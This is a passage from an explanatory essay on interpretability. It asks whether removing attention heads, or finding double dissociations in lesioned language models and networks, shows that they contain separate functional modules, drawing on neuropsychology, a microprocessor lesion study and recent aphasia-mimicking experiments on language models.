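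This is a correlation, and Bansal and colleagues claim no causal link. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the effect of removing token induction heads and function vector heads, which carry information about the task, in 12 language models. Learning from worked examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models.

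They also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads and change their role during training. A head could therefore still score well on an induction test after the model starts using it mainly for something else. An overlap between two lists of heads would then partly reflect how the heads developed, and wouldn't show that both tasks now rely on the same mechanism.

### Why a double dissociation doesn't prove modules

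Neuropsychologists have often treated a double dissociation as the best evidence for separate modules in the mind. It shows that the two tasks don't both depend on a single shared resource. But damage can produce a double dissociation even in a network that has no separate part for either task.

Plaut (1995) analysed such a case in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. He used a small artificial network, which he had developed with Tim Shallice, that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. One pathway led from spelling to meaning, and another, the clean-up pathway, turned a roughly correct meaning into the exact one. Damage to the first pathway harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway harmed concrete words more. Yet both pathways processed every word. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they benefited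 more from the clean-up pathway, while abstract words relied more on the first pathway.

Lesions of the same kind and size also varied in their effects. A researcher who examined just one damaged network, as neuropsychologists often examine one patient, could be misled by an unusual case.

A defender of the method can reply that the double dissociation correctly showed that the two pathways do different work. The mistake would be to name the pathways after the tasks that failed, as if one were for abstract words and the other for concrete words. By the same reasoning, a double dissociation between two sets of attention heads is good evidence that their functions differ, but weak evidence about what those functions are. Feucht and colleagues had separate evidence about what the concept heads do, because patching them changed the meaning of the output in a predictable way.

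The worry about unusual cases is less serious for language models. Researchers notice patients partly because their deficits are striking, whereas experimenters can choose heads by a score before they know what removal will do. They can also repeat a removal on thousands of prompts and compare its effects with those of removing many random sets of heads.

Another reply is that results from such simple networks may not carry over to language models. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, note that the classic studies used small networks built to model specific human results. Large models learn from general text, which could make their parts more or less specialised. But all the heads in a transformer read from and write to the same residual stream, so there is no strong reason to expect them to be more isolated than the pathways in Plaut's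 network.

Jonas and Kording (2017) made a related point with a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some removals stopped every game, some stopped none, and some stopped only one. Each transistor in the last group is part of a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game happened to need when the others didn't. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specifically for Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

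The same mistake is possible with attention heads. If removing some heads harms translation but not arithmetic, the removal may have disrupted an operation that many untested tasks also need.

The processor does have modules, however, including separate circuits for arithmetic and for storing numbers, so it isn't a straightforward argument against them. Removing single transistors damaged these modules without revealing their boundaries, and removing larger groups might have worked better. Researchers who study heads also have evidence besides removal. They can measure where a head attends, calculate what it writes, and insert its output into another run. Similarly, someone who recorded a transistor's inputs and outputs would have a better chance of recognising an adder than someone who only observed which games failed.

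### Removing parts until the output resembles aphasia

Several recent studies damage a language model and compare what it writes with the speech of people who have aphasia from brain damage. Speech is slow and fragmentary in Broca's aphasia, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but conveys little. If damage to different parts of a model reliably produced these two patterns, that would suggest the parts have separate functions.

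In five models with about a billion parameters each, Roll and colleagues zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. They did this in both the attention layers and the processing blocks that follow them, and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms. Because an attention matrix covers all the heads in its layer, the experiment can't isolate particular heads, but it does show how much the larger parts of a model differ.

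The effects of damaging attention and damaging the processing blocks differ in degree. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after damage to attention and in 59.4% after damage to the processing blocks. Damage to the processing blocks led more often to vague, repetitive or off-topic text, while damage to attention had a relatively larger effect on fluency and on errors that resemble mistakes in speech sounds. Damage to early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning. Every kind of symptom occurred, but in proportions largely unlike those in 6,000 passages from people with and without aphasia. In a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing one component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers at once. These results fit distributed processing better than a set of separate language modules.

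*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* removed individual heads instead, then restored those that the effect didn't need. Across 11 models, its classifier labelled the output with the intended kind of aphasia in 54 of 66 combinations of model, storytelling task and target. The number of heads that had to stay removed varied widely. In Pythia-6.9B, removing one head was enough to make the Cinderella story Wernicke-like, while making it Broca-like required removing 578 of the model's 1,024 heads. Because that is more than half the heads, the Broca-like result is little evidence of concentration.

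For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads in the 54 sets, restoring that head alone while the rest of its set stayed removed was enough to undo the effect. This is weaker evidence for tightly organised units than it looks, because the method largely guarantees it, as noted in the paper. The method stops putting heads back only when restoring any one of those still removed would lose the effect, so testing them one by one afterwards mostly repeats its last step. Only seven sets, for which this step never finished, could have given a very different answer, and 91% to 99% of their heads were needed too.

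A second test was less circular. The experimenters gave one head its normal output while the model read the prompt, but kept it removed while the model wrote the answer. This undid the aphasia-like effect for 3,579 of the 4,600 heads but rarely repaired the model. The classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as garbled machine output and only 13% as normal speech. Removing a random direction from the model's internal vectors also undid 50 or 51 of the 54 effects. Evidently, almost any further disturbance turned the aphasia-like answers into something else, so a head that is needed for such an answer may not contribute a particular function.

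The sets for the two kinds of aphasia also overlap heavily. In the 13 cases where the method found both sets for the same model and task, the sets shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. The median overlap was 54% of the smaller set. On the adjusted scale used above, the pooled overlap is about 0.55, close to the figures for OPT-66B. One pair in Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 220 of the shared heads, but without it the overlap is still about four times the number expected by chance. Some heads entered both sets because they tied in both rankings and the method broke ties in the same order. Without those heads, the overlap falls to 383, compared with 156 expected by chance.

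Heads whose removal made a story more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. Removing the sets chosen for Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts, although it did harm language more generally. With heads removed, the models typically got 4 of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition right, compared with 8.5 when intact. These results look more like general damage that happened to resemble one type of aphasia in one answer than like evidence for the paper's conclusion that language functions can be isolated in discrete circuits.

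The same study got a much cleaner separation without removing any heads. For each type of aphasia, the researchers subtracted a model's average internal vector for healthy speakers' transcripts from its average for patients' transcripts. They then added this difference to the residual stream at one layer while the model generated text. Two experts labelled answers from seven models to prompts the researchers had not used to choose the layer or the strength of the addition. An answer counts in the table if either expert gave it the label.

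| Difference added | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia minus healthy speech | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke's aphasia minus healthy speech | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

Two vectors that point in similar directions, with median cosine similarities between 0.79 and 0.90, produced this double dissociation. The layer and strength could differ between the two types, which may explain part of the contrast. But in both cases, every later head and processing block receives the altered residual stream. As in Plaut's network, a double dissociation can arise without a separate set of parts for each half of the pattern.
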